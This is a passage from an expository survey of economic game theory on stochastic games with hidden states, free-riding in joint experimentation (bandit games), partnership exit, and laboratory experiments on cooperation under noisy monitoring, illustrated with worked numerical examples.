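Equilibrium payoffs may also have no limit as δ goes to 1. In an example by Renault and Ziliotto, two players who observe each other's actions can get ½ each in one part of the game only by choosing an outcome worth (1, 0) for N periods and then switching permanently to one worth (0, 1). The split is equal only if δᴺ = ½. Some whole number N satisfies this when δ is 0.5, 0.707, 0.794 or one of infinitely many other values approaching 1. At those values player 2 can get up to ½ in the whole game, and at all others player 2 gets nothing. A coin toss that both players can see solves the problem by letting them choose between the two outcomes at random.

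In their main example, the players see each other's actions and know the current payoffs, but they receive only an imperfect public signal about which of 13 states the game is in. Every equilibrium gives each player a payoff between 0.25 and 0.35 for one set of discount factors, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for another. Both sets contain values arbitrarily close to 1, so equilibrium payoffs keep jumping between the two ranges as the players become more patient. Neither communication through a mediator nor small changes in the payoffs prevent this.

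The players see every action, so hidden effort does not cause this failure. When nobody sees the state, the players' shared belief about it becomes the state variable, and that belief can take infinitely many values even if there are finitely many states. The 2011 theorems assume finitely many states, so they do not apply.

Yamamoto (2018), in *Stochastic Games with Hidden States*, found a general condition under which the initial belief no longer matters for patient players. A folk theorem follows if this condition holds, the players observe each other's actions, and they can use a public random device. The example with 13 states must violate at least one of the theorem's assumptions, because its equilibrium payoffs do not converge.

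Hidden effort adds a further difficulty. In a version of Green and Porter's cartel where demand undergoes lasting shifts that no firm can observe, a firm that secretly overproduced has less reason than the others to take a low price as a sign of weak demand. The firms' beliefs about demand therefore diverge, and they may disagree about which outputs are best for the group. *We Can Cooperate Even When the Monitoring Structure Will Never Be Known* (Yamamoto, 2017) solved this problem in a setting that includes this cartel.

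In Yamamoto's solution, the firms divide time into long blocks and begin each block by acting as if they shared a made-up belief about the hidden state. Under mild conditions, this initial belief has little effect on what happens later in the block, so even a wrong one lowers patient firms' payoffs by almost nothing. The punishments deter deviations whatever the true state is, so the firms need not agree on the state either. This requires signals that distinguish the hidden states as well as the players' actions, and with them patient players can approximate every feasible and individually rational payoff.

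*Folk Theorems for Social Learning* (2026) studies players who can learn about a hidden state only from their own signals and from what others do. With two states, two actions and two signals, a large population of patient players can earn almost the payoff they would if they knew the state. The size of the population matters because no single signal reveals the state.

### What better monitoring is worth

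When the rank conditions hold, more accurate signals cannot improve on what very patient players can already achieve. Kim and Obara (2025), in *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games*, therefore ask what players gain from better monitoring when the folk theorem fails. By the usual standard, one signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. In repeated games, a more informative signal never shrinks the set of PPE payoffs at a given δ. In stochastic games it can, because the next state both provides evidence of what the players did and determines what they can promise each other. Kim and Obara show that, in the limit as δ goes to 1, a more informative signal does not shrink the set of payoffs that players can support from every starting state.

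They also use a broader standard, under which a signal can count as better even if it seldom arrives. In the repeated partnership, suppose that the partners punish each other jointly and can choose between two kinds of evidence. With yearly accounts that have a likelihood ratio of 3, they can get at most 1.5 each. They could instead use an auditor who comes in one randomly chosen year out of ten and finds a problem with probability 0.1 if both worked that year and 0.4 if one shirked. The ratio is then 4, and patient partners can get 1.67 each. They need a δ of about 0.95, compared with 0.67 if the auditor came every year, because rarer findings require a heavier punishment. If they are that patient, the years without an audit do not lower their payoffs.

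Kim and Obara prove a similar result for strongly symmetric equilibria in stochastic partnerships where results depend only on the members' total effort. If monitoring strictly improves, by a version of their standard, the best payoff that very patient members can sustain in such equilibria strictly rises.

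## When partners stop a joint experiment, since 1999

In many joint projects, the state of the game is the partners' belief about whether the project is any good. They pay to test it, all of them learn from any success, and they grow more pessimistic as long as none comes. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris began the study of such games in 1999. Economists call them bandit games, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because each player keeps choosing between a safe machine with a known payout and a risky one that may be better or worse. Everyone benefits from what one player learns, so each would like the others to do the testing.

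### Two companies and a new oil field

Suppose two companies each have one drilling rig. In an old field, a rig earns 1 a year. In a new field, a rig earns nothing if the field is dry. If the field is good, a rig strikes oil once every ten years on average, and each strike is worth 20, so it earns an average of 2 a year. Each company keeps its own oil but sees where the other drills and what it finds. The first strike by either company proves that the new field is good, and both then drill there for ever. They discount the future at 10 per cent a year and at first think the new field is as likely to be good as dry.

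Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, solved games of this kind. Consider first a company on its own that believes the field is good with probability p. Drilling there instead of in the old field costs it 1 − 2p a year in expected earnings. It strikes oil at a rate of 0.1p a year, and a strike raises its later earnings from 1 to 2 a year, which is worth 1/0.1 = 10 today. At the belief where the company is about to give up, it gains nothing else by drilling a moment longer, so it stops when

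1 − 2p = 0.1p × 10,

which gives p = 1/3. This is the single-agent threshold.

If the two companies cooperate, they count the gain of 10 twice, because a strike by either tells both where to drill. They stop when 1 − 2p = 2p, at p = 1/4. In general, with N companies, a safe income s, an average income g from a good field, a strike rate λ and a discount rate r, the efficient threshold is

p = rs / (rg + Nλ(g − s)).

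Each year that one rig drills without a strike lowers the odds of a good field by about 10 per cent. Starting from even odds, the companies reach a probability of 1/3 after 6.9 years of drilling in total, counting both rigs, and 1/4 after 11. If the field is good, they miss it half the time by stopping at 1/3 and a third of the time by stopping at 1/4.

### The last company to drill

If each company in a Markov equilibrium, with the belief as the state, switches fields only a finite number of times as the belief falls, one of them must be the last to drill in the new field. Its drilling can bring the other company back only through a strike. After a strike the last company has nothing left to learn, so it gains nothing from the other's return. It is therefore in the same position as a company on its own, and it stops when the belief falls to 1/3.

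The same holds for any number of companies. Ten companies ought to continue until p = 1/12, and would then miss a good field one time in eleven, but in these equilibria they stop at 1/3 and miss it half the time.

The companies also drill too slowly before they stop. Keller and colleagues let players divide their time between the two options, and found a single symmetric Markov equilibrium. In the example, both companies drill full-time in the new field until the belief falls to about 46 per cent, and then cut back. At 40 per cent, each spends only 14 per cent of its time there, although full-time drilling would be efficient. Taking turns is better because one rig is always at work in the new field, and the companies do better the more evenly they share the drilling.

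If the companies take turns infinitely often, in ever shorter shifts, no company is ever the last to drill, and they can get arbitrarily close to the efficient threshold, though still too slowly. As with the flood wall, each side makes a small contribution because the other will then make the next one. This requires continuous time, because if companies can change fields only at fixed intervals, however short, some shift has to be the last.

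A single success may be encouraging without proving that the option being tested is good. Even a mediocre drug, for example, cures some patients. A player may then keep testing below the single-agent threshold, hoping that a success will bring the others back, because their further results would still be informative. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, show that this encouragement effect, which Bolton and Harris discovered, requires both that the player's testing make the others more likely to return and that their return benefit the player.

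Greater patience lowers both thresholds towards zero, but the single-agent threshold becomes N times the efficient one. The proportional gap in payoffs is smaller. The table gives average yearly payoffs in the oil example. In any equilibrium, the companies' average payoff is at least the figure in the first payoff column and at most the figure in the second.

| Discount rate | One company alone | Two companies, efficient |
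|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 1% | 1.36 | 1.41 |
| 0.1% | 1.47 | 1.48 |

If the companies knew from the start whether the field was good, their expected payoff would be 1.5. Very patient companies get close to that even if they learn nothing from each other, because the time they spend finding out is short compared with the time they have to use the answer. Free-riding is therefore a problem for moderately patient companies.

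### Threatening to stop

Each company in this example sees everything the other does, so hidden effort cannot explain the inefficiency. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2022), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, asked how much of it comes from the restriction to Markov strategies, which rule out any threat to punish a company that stops drilling early. The folk theorems for stochastic games do not apply here because they require a state that keeps changing, and the state in this game is a belief, which eventually settles.

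In their equilibria, everybody experiments as long as the belief is above some low threshold. If one player stops too soon, they all stop until a random draw that everyone can see ends the punishment, though at very optimistic beliefs they keep experimenting even while being punished. These equilibria are strongly symmetric, but unlike in the partnerships with noisy accounts, the joint punishments don't lower the players' payoffs, because the players see each other's choices and so never trigger a punishment by accident. As the time between decisions shrinks, no other equilibrium gives the players a higher average payoff.

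Threats solve only part of the two oil companies' problem. Both now drill full-time until the belief reaches 1/3, which raises the payoff from 1.15 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium to 1.18. The payoff remains below the efficient 1.19 because they still stop at 1/3. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, found that even a mediator who coordinates the players cannot get them to keep experimenting past the single-agent threshold. Hiding the players' results from each other can help. If success is not too likely in any one period and the players start out optimistic enough, they can then behave efficiently by exchanging simple, unverifiable messages.

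The Markov restriction explains the slow drilling, but the early stop has to do with the news. Suppose there are N companies with one rig each. At the efficient threshold, a short spell of drilling costs a company N times what the information is worth to it, so it would rather not drill. But if its refusal makes everyone stop, the cost it saves on one rig equals the value of the information it loses from all N. The threat would therefore give each company the same incentives as the whole group.

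The others are already drilling when a company leaves. If one of them strikes oil at that moment, everyone learns that the field is good and drills there from then on, and nobody can punish the company that left. That company has lost only the chance that its own rig would strike oil, so it faces the same trade-off as it would alone.

When news is less conclusive, players can still punish each other after a success. If a success raises the belief only a little, it may stay below the single-agent threshold, where no player wants to experiment unless the others do. The players can then all stop despite the good news. Hörner, Klein and Rady show that when news comes only in jumps, players can reach efficiency in the limit of short periods if and only if one success at the efficient threshold does not lift the belief above the single-agent threshold.

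Earnings can also convey information through their small everyday fluctuations, which Hörner, Klein and Rady model as a Brownian component, or diffusion. The belief then constantly shifts up or down by small amounts. A small rise leaves it below the single-agent threshold, so the players can carry out the threat. A rise is also about as likely as a fall, so a player who stays always has a chance of better prospects. The size of the belief's typical move is proportional to the square root of the time that passes. If the period between decisions is a hundredth as long, skipping one saves a hundredth as much but gives up prospects still worth roughly a tenth as much. When periods are short enough, skipping is never worthwhile, and players can get as close to the efficient threshold as they like.

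In one of their numerical examples, five players choose between a safe income of 1 and a risky source of lump sums worth 1.5, which arrive five times as often if the source is good as they do if it is bad. The table shows the beliefs at which experimentation ends. For the last column, they add a Brownian component with an average of 0.1 if the source is good and 0 if it is bad, and a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time.

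| | Jumps only | Jumps and a Brownian component |
|---|---|---|
| One player alone | 0.455 | 0.45 |
| Symmetric Markov equilibrium | 0.450 | 0.40 |
| Best equilibrium | 0.399 | 0.27 |
| Efficient | 0.270 | 0.27 |

With jumps only, a success at a belief of 0.27 would raise the belief to 0.65, where even a lone player experiments. The Brownian component provides very little information about the source, but enough to make efficiency possible. With hidden effort, Brownian signals have the opposite effect and make joint punishments useless in short periods. In the joint experiment, players don't need to infer each other's effort from the fluctuations.

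When news arrives in jumps, patience helps but does not always make the efficient threshold reachable. One success multiplies the odds that the source is good by a fixed factor, five in this example. With N players, the odds at the single-agent threshold are always less than N times the odds at the efficient threshold, and approach that multiple as players become more patient. Five players therefore cannot reach the efficient threshold at any discount rate, but six can if they are patient enough.

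In their survey *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) report that strongly symmetric equilibria are also efficient when the only news is bad, as with a machine that may break down. It is less clear whether people would find such equilibria. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) report that subjects in a laboratory version of the oil companies' game free-rode and frequently switched back and forth. This behavior does not fit the simple common threshold of the best equilibrium.

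### Collaborators who cannot see each other work

In *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011), team members work on a project that may be impossible, and none of them sees how hard the others are working. One success finishes the project and rewards all of them, but each bears the burden of their own work.

Suppose two researchers in different cities are looking for a proof that may not exist. If it exists, one researcher working full-time would find it in a year on average. A proof is worth 4 to each of them, whoever finds it, and a year of full-time work costs 1. Let p be the probability that a proof exists. Their combined reward is 8, so together they should continue while 8p is above 1 and stop when p falls to 12.5 per cent. A researcher who counts only their own reward stops at 25 per cent.

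They could at least work full-time until then, but each is tempted to put the work off. A year's work is worth 4p − 1 to a researcher, so a delay costs r(4p − 1) per unit of time. During the delay, the other researcher, working at a fraction u of full-time, finds the proof at a rate of pu, and then the first no longer has to do the work, which saves 1. In the symmetric equilibrium these two effects balance:

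pu = r(4p − 1), or u = r(4 − 1/p).

At a discount rate of 10 per cent and an initial belief of 50 per cent, each partner works 20 per cent of the time at the start, 16 per cent after a year without success and 3 per cent after five years. Their belief falls towards 25 per cent but never reaches it. The collaboration dwindles but does not end, and Bonatti and Hörner found that this holds in general.

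The discount rate multiplies the whole expression for u, so more patient researchers work less. At 1 per cent they start at 2 per cent of full-time, and everything takes ten times as long. They also discount each year of delay a tenth as much, so each expects 0.78 at either rate. Full-time work down to the efficient threshold would be worth 0.99 at the higher rate and 1.01 at the lower. Unlike the oil companies, these partners gain nothing from patience, because the added delay offsets its benefit.

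Adding members makes the team slower. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, two researchers together do 40 per cent of one full-time job at the start, three do 30 per cent, and ten do 22 per cent.

The researchers do worse when they can see each other's effort. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium, they then start at only 4.5 per cent of full-time effort, and each has an expected payoff of just 0.45. Hörner and Skrzypacz explain that if one researcher is seen to slack off, the lack of a proof is weaker evidence that none exists, so the other stays more optimistic and works harder later. This gives each a reason to slack that is absent when effort is hidden, because the other cannot react. For projects where the only possible news is bad, the effect is reversed, because visible slacking discourages the others.

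Hidden effort still does harm, because it rules out the threats that made the oil companies drill full-time. Until somebody succeeds, the researchers see only that nobody has succeeded, however hard each of them worked. A success ends the project, so they can never treat a partner who slacked differently from one who did not. The slow pace therefore comes from hidden effort, not from the choice of equilibrium concept. The total amount of work is low for a different reason, because each researcher counts only their own share of the reward.

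A deadline reduces the delay, since nobody can put off work beyond it. If the two researchers have to give up after about five months, they can both work full-time until then in equilibrium. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, each then expects a payoff of 0.79 instead of 0.78. The gain is small because they stop at a belief of 29 per cent, when a lone researcher would still find it worthwhile to continue. They have to keep to the deadline despite this.

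Deadlines can cause a different problem when partners do not automatically see each other's successes. In *Delay and Deadlines*, Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014) found that unsuccessful partners free-ride while the deadline is far off, and that successful ones hide their success as the deadline approaches, to keep the others working. Slow results can also interrupt the steady decline in effort. In *Racing with a rearview mirror*, Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026) found that when rival investors race, a long enough lag in results makes investment stop and start again.

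### Leaving for good

The oil companies could return to the new field whenever they liked. Making exit permanent would solve their problem. A company that left could not come back after the other struck oil, so it could not free-ride, and each would do best to stay until the efficient threshold. Hörner and Skrzypacz note that this holds in all the basic bandit models. But the result depends on the leaver getting nothing from what the others find later or from what the group has found so far.

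Members of a research alliance usually take something with them when they leave. In 1993 the US government and the big American car makers set up a partnership to develop fuel-efficient cars. After it dissolved in 2001, the companies used what they had learned to build their own models. *Collective Progress* (Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv, 2023) studies such alliances. The members try out one variation of a technology after another, and the value of the latest variation moves up and down like a Brownian path. Each member pays a running cost and can leave at any time with the best version found so far, but cannot rejoin.

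A member leaves when the latest value has fallen too far below the best one found so far, since finding something better would then take a long and costly search. Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv show that the member leaves when the gap reaches σ²/(2c), where c is the member's yearly cost and σ is the speed of the search, measured by how much the value typically moves in a year. If three firms each add 1 to the speed while they take part, the speed is 3 with all of them searching, and the gap at which a member leaves is 9/(2c).

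| | Yearly cost | Critical fall with three firms | With two firms | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A** | 3 | 1.5 | – | – |
| **Firm B** | 1.5 | 3 | 1.33 | – |
| **Firm C** | 0.2 | 22.5 | 10 | 2.5 |

Firm A leaves when the value has fallen by 1.5. This slows the search, so B's threshold for leaving drops from a fall of 3 to 1.33. The value has already fallen further than that, so B leaves at the same moment. C continues alone until the fall reaches 2.5. Such exit waves happen at random times, but which firms leave together, and in what order, is fixed from the start.

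Firm A ignores the damage its departure does to the others. If all three had kept going until the value had fallen by 2.87, their combined expected payoff would have been 4.3 instead of 3.5. Members who can choose their own speed may also search too slowly, because each benefits from the others' efforts.

Firms leave too early because exit is irreversible. A firm that has left has already taken its payoff, so the others can no longer punish it. The inefficiency therefore occurs in every equilibrium, not only in those with Markov strategies. Hidden effort does not explain it either, since the firms observe each other's search.

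### When a better project is worse for everyone

Sometimes a partner who leaves still benefits from the work of those who stay. A founder who quits a start-up may keep shares in it, and a country that withdraws from a climate agreement benefits from other countries' emissions cuts. Xu's *Strategic exits in stochastic partnerships* (2026) shows that a rise in profits can leave every partner in such a partnership worse off, which he calls the curse of profitability.

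Two partners run a project. Each receives revenue of X and pays a cost of 1 a year. If one leaves, the leaver pays nothing and still receives, say, 0.85X. The one who stays receives 0.9X but pays 2.25, so continues alone only if X is above 2.5. For now, X is constant.

| | X = 2.4 | X = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Each partner if both stay | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| The partner who leaves first | 0 | 2.21 |
| The partner left behind | 0 | 0.09 |

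When the project's profitability is 2.4, both partners stay, because if one left, the other would close the project down. At 2.6, the other would carry on, so each wants to leave first. Both try to leave immediately, and if a coin toss decides who succeeds, each gets 1.15 on average, less than the 1.40 they got from the less profitable project.

In this simplified case the partner who wins the toss still gains. In Xu's model X fluctuates, and even the leaver can lose. Suppose the discount rate is 10 per cent and X has a yearly volatility of 20 per cent. A partner left alone would now put up with some losses in the hope that X would rise, and quit only when X fell to 1.6. Someone who left when X was 1.7 could therefore expect the project to close fairly soon, and would get an average of only 0.22 a year, compared with at least 0.70 if both had stayed. A leaver would prefer to wait until X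 was higher and the other partner was less likely to quit soon. But waiting is risky when the other partner also wants to leave, so partners leave too early.

The curse appears only if leavers keep enough of the revenue and the partners depend on each other moderately. If running the project alone is very hard, the project would close after one partner left, even when profits are high, so neither leaves to free-ride. If running it alone is easy, the remaining partner would carry on even at low profits, so there is no range of profits in which both stay for fear that leaving would close the project.

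Both partners see everything in this model, and Xu proves that the best Markov equilibrium is also the best subgame perfect one, so more elaborate threats would not help. As in the research alliances, the inefficiency comes from exit. Under some conditions, the curse persists even when partners can return at a cost. Both partners can end up better off if one promises never to leave first. That partner gives up the chance to free-ride, but the other no longer has to hurry.

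## Laboratory tests of cooperation under noisy monitoring, since 2009

Folk theorems describe the payoffs that patient players could reach but don't predict which ones they will reach. In the repeated partnership, shirking for ever is an equilibrium at every δ, even when both partners could be far better off. Economists study what people do in such games by paying students to play them on computers.

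### Patience in a one-hour session

A laboratory game can't go on for ever, so experimenters end it at random. After each round, the computer continues the game with a fixed probability, for example 0.9. Players who want to earn as much as possible should give next round's payoff a weight of 0.9, because there is one chance in ten that the round won't take place. The continuation probability stands in for δ. When a game ends, the players get new partners and start again, so they can learn from several games in one session.

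Ending games at random limits how much patience an experiment can induce. With a continuation probability δ of 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average. At 0.99 it would last a hundred, more than any whole session in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009), where sessions of about an hour had between 66 and 91 rounds. Experimenters therefore cannot observe what happens as δ goes to 1, but they can hold δ fixed, vary the noise, and compare what people earn with what the best equilibrium would give them.

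### Noisier prices, lower profits

Aoyagi and Fréchette ran their experiment with 240 students at Ohio State University and a continuation probability of 0.9. Their game is a simple version of Green and Porter's cartel model, in which two players each choose low or high output. Each gets 25 points if both choose low and 16 if both choose high. If only one chooses high, that player gets 28 and the other gets 15.

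The players did not see each other's choices, and learned their own points only when the game ended. After each round both saw the same number, which worked like a market price. It averaged 20 if both had restricted output, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. The number included a random error, whose standard deviation differed between sessions. Some groups saw the number without any error and others saw no number. In another treatment the number had no error but players changed partners after every round, so each round was a one-shot game.

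The table scales payoffs so that 0 is the one-shot equilibrium (16 points) and 1 is full cooperation (25 points). It omits the earliest games of each session, when subjects were still learning.

| What the players saw | Highest likelihood ratio | Best symmetric equilibrium | Subjects' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number | no limit | 1 | 0.85 |
| Error with standard deviation 1.4 | 7.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
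| Error with standard deviation 5.7 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Error with standard deviation 14.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No number | – | 0 | 0.27 |
| Exact number, new partner every round | – | 0 | 0.42 |

The equilibrium payoffs match the formula for joint punishment, π − g/(ℓ − 1). On this scale π is 1, and a player who overproduces gains 3 points out of a possible 9, so g is ⅓. With a likelihood ratio ℓ of 7.4, the best payoff is 1 − 0.333/6.4, or 0.95.

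The distribution of the errors caps the likelihood ratio. A number of 5 is no stronger evidence of overproduction than a number of 15, so patient players gain nothing by waiting for more extreme results before punishing. The best symmetric payoffs would therefore be the same at δ = 0.99 or 0.999 as at 0.9. With the largest error, no symmetric equilibrium allows any cooperation, however patient the players are.

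Subjects earned less as the noise increased, and each drop was statistically significant. They earned less than they would have in the best symmetric equilibrium when the signal was good, and more when it was poor.

The one-shot treatment helps to explain the excess. No equilibrium allows cooperation there, yet subjects still earned 0.42. Aoyagi and Fréchette had chosen payoffs that encourage cooperation. In earlier experiments with less favourable payoffs, cooperation between changing partners had fallen to around 5 per cent or lower. With the noisiest signal, subjects earned 0.47, which is not significantly different from 0.42, so repetition seems to have added little or nothing, as the theory predicts.

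The 0.70 with the middle level of noise is harder to explain, because it is well above both 0.49 and 0.42. Asymmetric equilibria can sometimes give higher payoffs than symmetric ones, but Aoyagi and Fréchette doubt that this is the reason, since subjects also earned more than predicted where no equilibrium has any cooperation. They suggest that subjects make mistakes, and that these raise payoffs when the best strategy is nearly always to defect, because most mistakes are then accidental cooperation. Most mistakes are accidental defections, which lower payoffs, when the best strategy is nearly always to cooperate.

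With experience, people behaved more as the theory predicts. Average payoffs were almost the same in all treatments at first but differed by the third game. In the last game, 85 per cent of first-round choices were cooperative in the treatments with a cooperative equilibrium, compared with 41 per cent in the others. People who saw no number cooperated less than people who changed partners every round, which Aoyagi and Fréchette had not expected. One possible reason is that people who changed partners could respond to what had just happened to them.

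Few subjects seem to have used a grim trigger. In most treatments, the rule that best fits their choices is to cooperate if the latest number is above some threshold and to defect otherwise. This rule resembles the temporary punishment in Levin's example. A price war that always lasts one round fits the data poorly. Subjects also paid some attention to the number when the error was largest, although in theory they had no reason to.

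### Giving the benefit of the doubt

The number in that experiment could not show which player had overproduced. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied a game in which the signals do distinguish one player's actions from the other's. Their 384 subjects at Harvard played a prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 7/8, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session, while defecting left both players' points unchanged.

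In most sessions the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Both players saw the resulting moves, but only the player whose move had been reversed knew about the reversal. A defection could therefore be deliberate or accidental, but both players always knew whose it was. The signals meet the identifiability conditions of the 1994 folk theorem, so very patient players could get close to full efficiency.

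When cooperation was worth only 3 points to the other player, defecting for ever was the only equilibrium, and subjects chose to cooperate in 32 per cent of rounds. The other benefits allowed cooperative equilibria, and the rates were 49 per cent for a benefit of 4, 61 per cent for 5 and 59 per cent for 8. (These rates, and those in the table below, come from the last four games of each session.)

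At the highest benefit, Fudenberg and colleagues also tried a lower error rate and no errors. The payoffs in the table follow from the cooperation rates.

| Benefit of 8 | No errors | Errors 1 time in 16 | Errors 1 time in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which subjects chose to cooperate | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Average points per round | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Points per round in a simple equilibrium | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
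| Cooperated right after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

Fudenberg and colleagues did not work out the best equilibrium, but simple strategies give a lower bound on what the players could have earned. Without errors, grim trigger gives them the full 6 points. With errors, they can both cooperate until both moves come out as defections in the same round, and then defect for good. At the higher error rate, this happens by accident in one round out of 64, and a single deliberate defection raises the chance to 7 in 64. The threat is more than enough to deter defection, and the players carry it out so rarely that each still gets 4.8 points. Mutual defection would give each player 0.75 points, because errors sometimes turn defection into cooperation. The subjects' 3.4 points are about two thirds of the way from the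 mutual defection payoff to the payoff in this equilibrium.

An error rate of one in 16 cost the subjects almost nothing because they became more tolerant. Many wrote afterwards that they had ignored a partner's first defection because they thought it was an accident. Such tolerance requires a longer memory. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the subjects who faced errors used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with about a quarter in games without errors. One popular strategy was to defect only after the partner had defected twice in a row.

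Waiting for two defections before retaliating also paid more than always defecting. With a benefit of 8 and the higher error rate, the expected payoffs were 29.7 and 21.0 points a game, respectively. Even so, an estimated 23 per cent of subjects always defected. That is the best reply to a partner who does the same, and someone who never tries anything else has little chance of discovering that most partners behave differently. Over the whole session, 16 per cent of subjects in this treatment defected in more than 85 per cent of their rounds.

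The tolerant players were not in equilibrium either. If everyone waits for two defections in a row before retaliating, a player can profit by defecting every other round. Of the strategies Fudenberg and colleagues considered, the best against the subjects' actual play was to defect in the first round and be tolerant from then on. Nobody seems to have used it, but it would have earned only 0.2 per cent more than the best strategy in use. There was also no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, in which players cooperate if both made the same move in the previous round. It is an equilibrium when the benefit is 8, and some evolutionary models had predicted that people would adopt it.

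Subjects may play something other than the best equilibrium, or no equilibrium, even when the game is simple and they have ten games to practise. Low earnings therefore don't show that the game has no better equilibrium. Some of Aoyagi and Fréchette's subjects earned more than any equilibrium allows, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only players who respond to each other optimally and care only about their own points.

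To test whether kindness also explained the tolerance, Fudenberg and colleagues had the subjects divide some money with a stranger who had no say in the split. Those who gave more were no more likely to overlook a partner's defection, so the tolerance seems to have been mostly strategic. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

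### When players see different signals

In both experiments, the players saw the same signal. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared such public signals with perfect monitoring and with private monitoring, in which each player gets a noisy signal that the other cannot see. The payoffs from each combination of actions were the same under all three kinds of monitoring.

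The subjects sustained cooperation in all three treatments. With either kind of noise, their strategies were more complex and more lenient than under perfect monitoring, which reduced the noise's harm to efficiency. Leniency therefore seems to arise both when the computer reverses people's moves, as it did at Harvard, and when only the information about the moves is unreliable.

### Reacting quickly

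Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed that firms that can respond quickly to a noisy price may be unable to collude at all. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo studied this effect in the laboratory in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*. Their subjects chose outputs in a repeated market with noisy prices, and the experimenters varied how long subjects had to wait before changing their output.

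Bigoni and colleagues expected collusion to be easiest when firms could react at an intermediate speed, because a shorter wait before reacting gives a cheat less time to profit but also tempts firms to punish on the basis of too few prices. They found that quick reactions no longer helped collusion once prices were noisy. The theory predicts a stronger effect, that collusion becomes impossible.

### Contributions that stay and beliefs that fall

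In an experiment published in 2023, Choi and colleagues tested gradual contribution by having two players contribute repeatedly to a public good. In some treatments the players could not take back what they had put in, and in some they saw each other's contributions only imperfectly.

Irreversibility and noise both lowered efficiency and made the outcome less equal, but in different ways. When contributions were irreversible, people contributed less in the early rounds. If one player started with a larger contribution than the other, the gap lasted because the more generous player could not withdraw the difference. Noise interfered with conditional cooperation. Many people will contribute as long as others do, but with imperfect monitoring they can't be sure whether others have. Pairs therefore contributed less, and their contributions did not recover over time.

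Guéron proved that any smooth noise should end irreversible contributions altogether. Choi and colleagues describe a milder effect, a lasting reduction in contributions. People who contribute because they expect others to do the same need not work out how cooperation would unravel.

In Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment, subjects playing the oil companies' game also departed from the best equilibrium by free-riding and often not stopping at a common threshold. Hoelzemann and Klein attribute the free-riding to strategic motives. At times a single "lonely pioneer" experimented while the others waited for the results.

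This looks more like the turn-taking equilibria of Keller and colleagues than the best equilibrium. Taking turns is slower, but it requires no threat, and a player can end up doing it just by waiting for someone else to go first.
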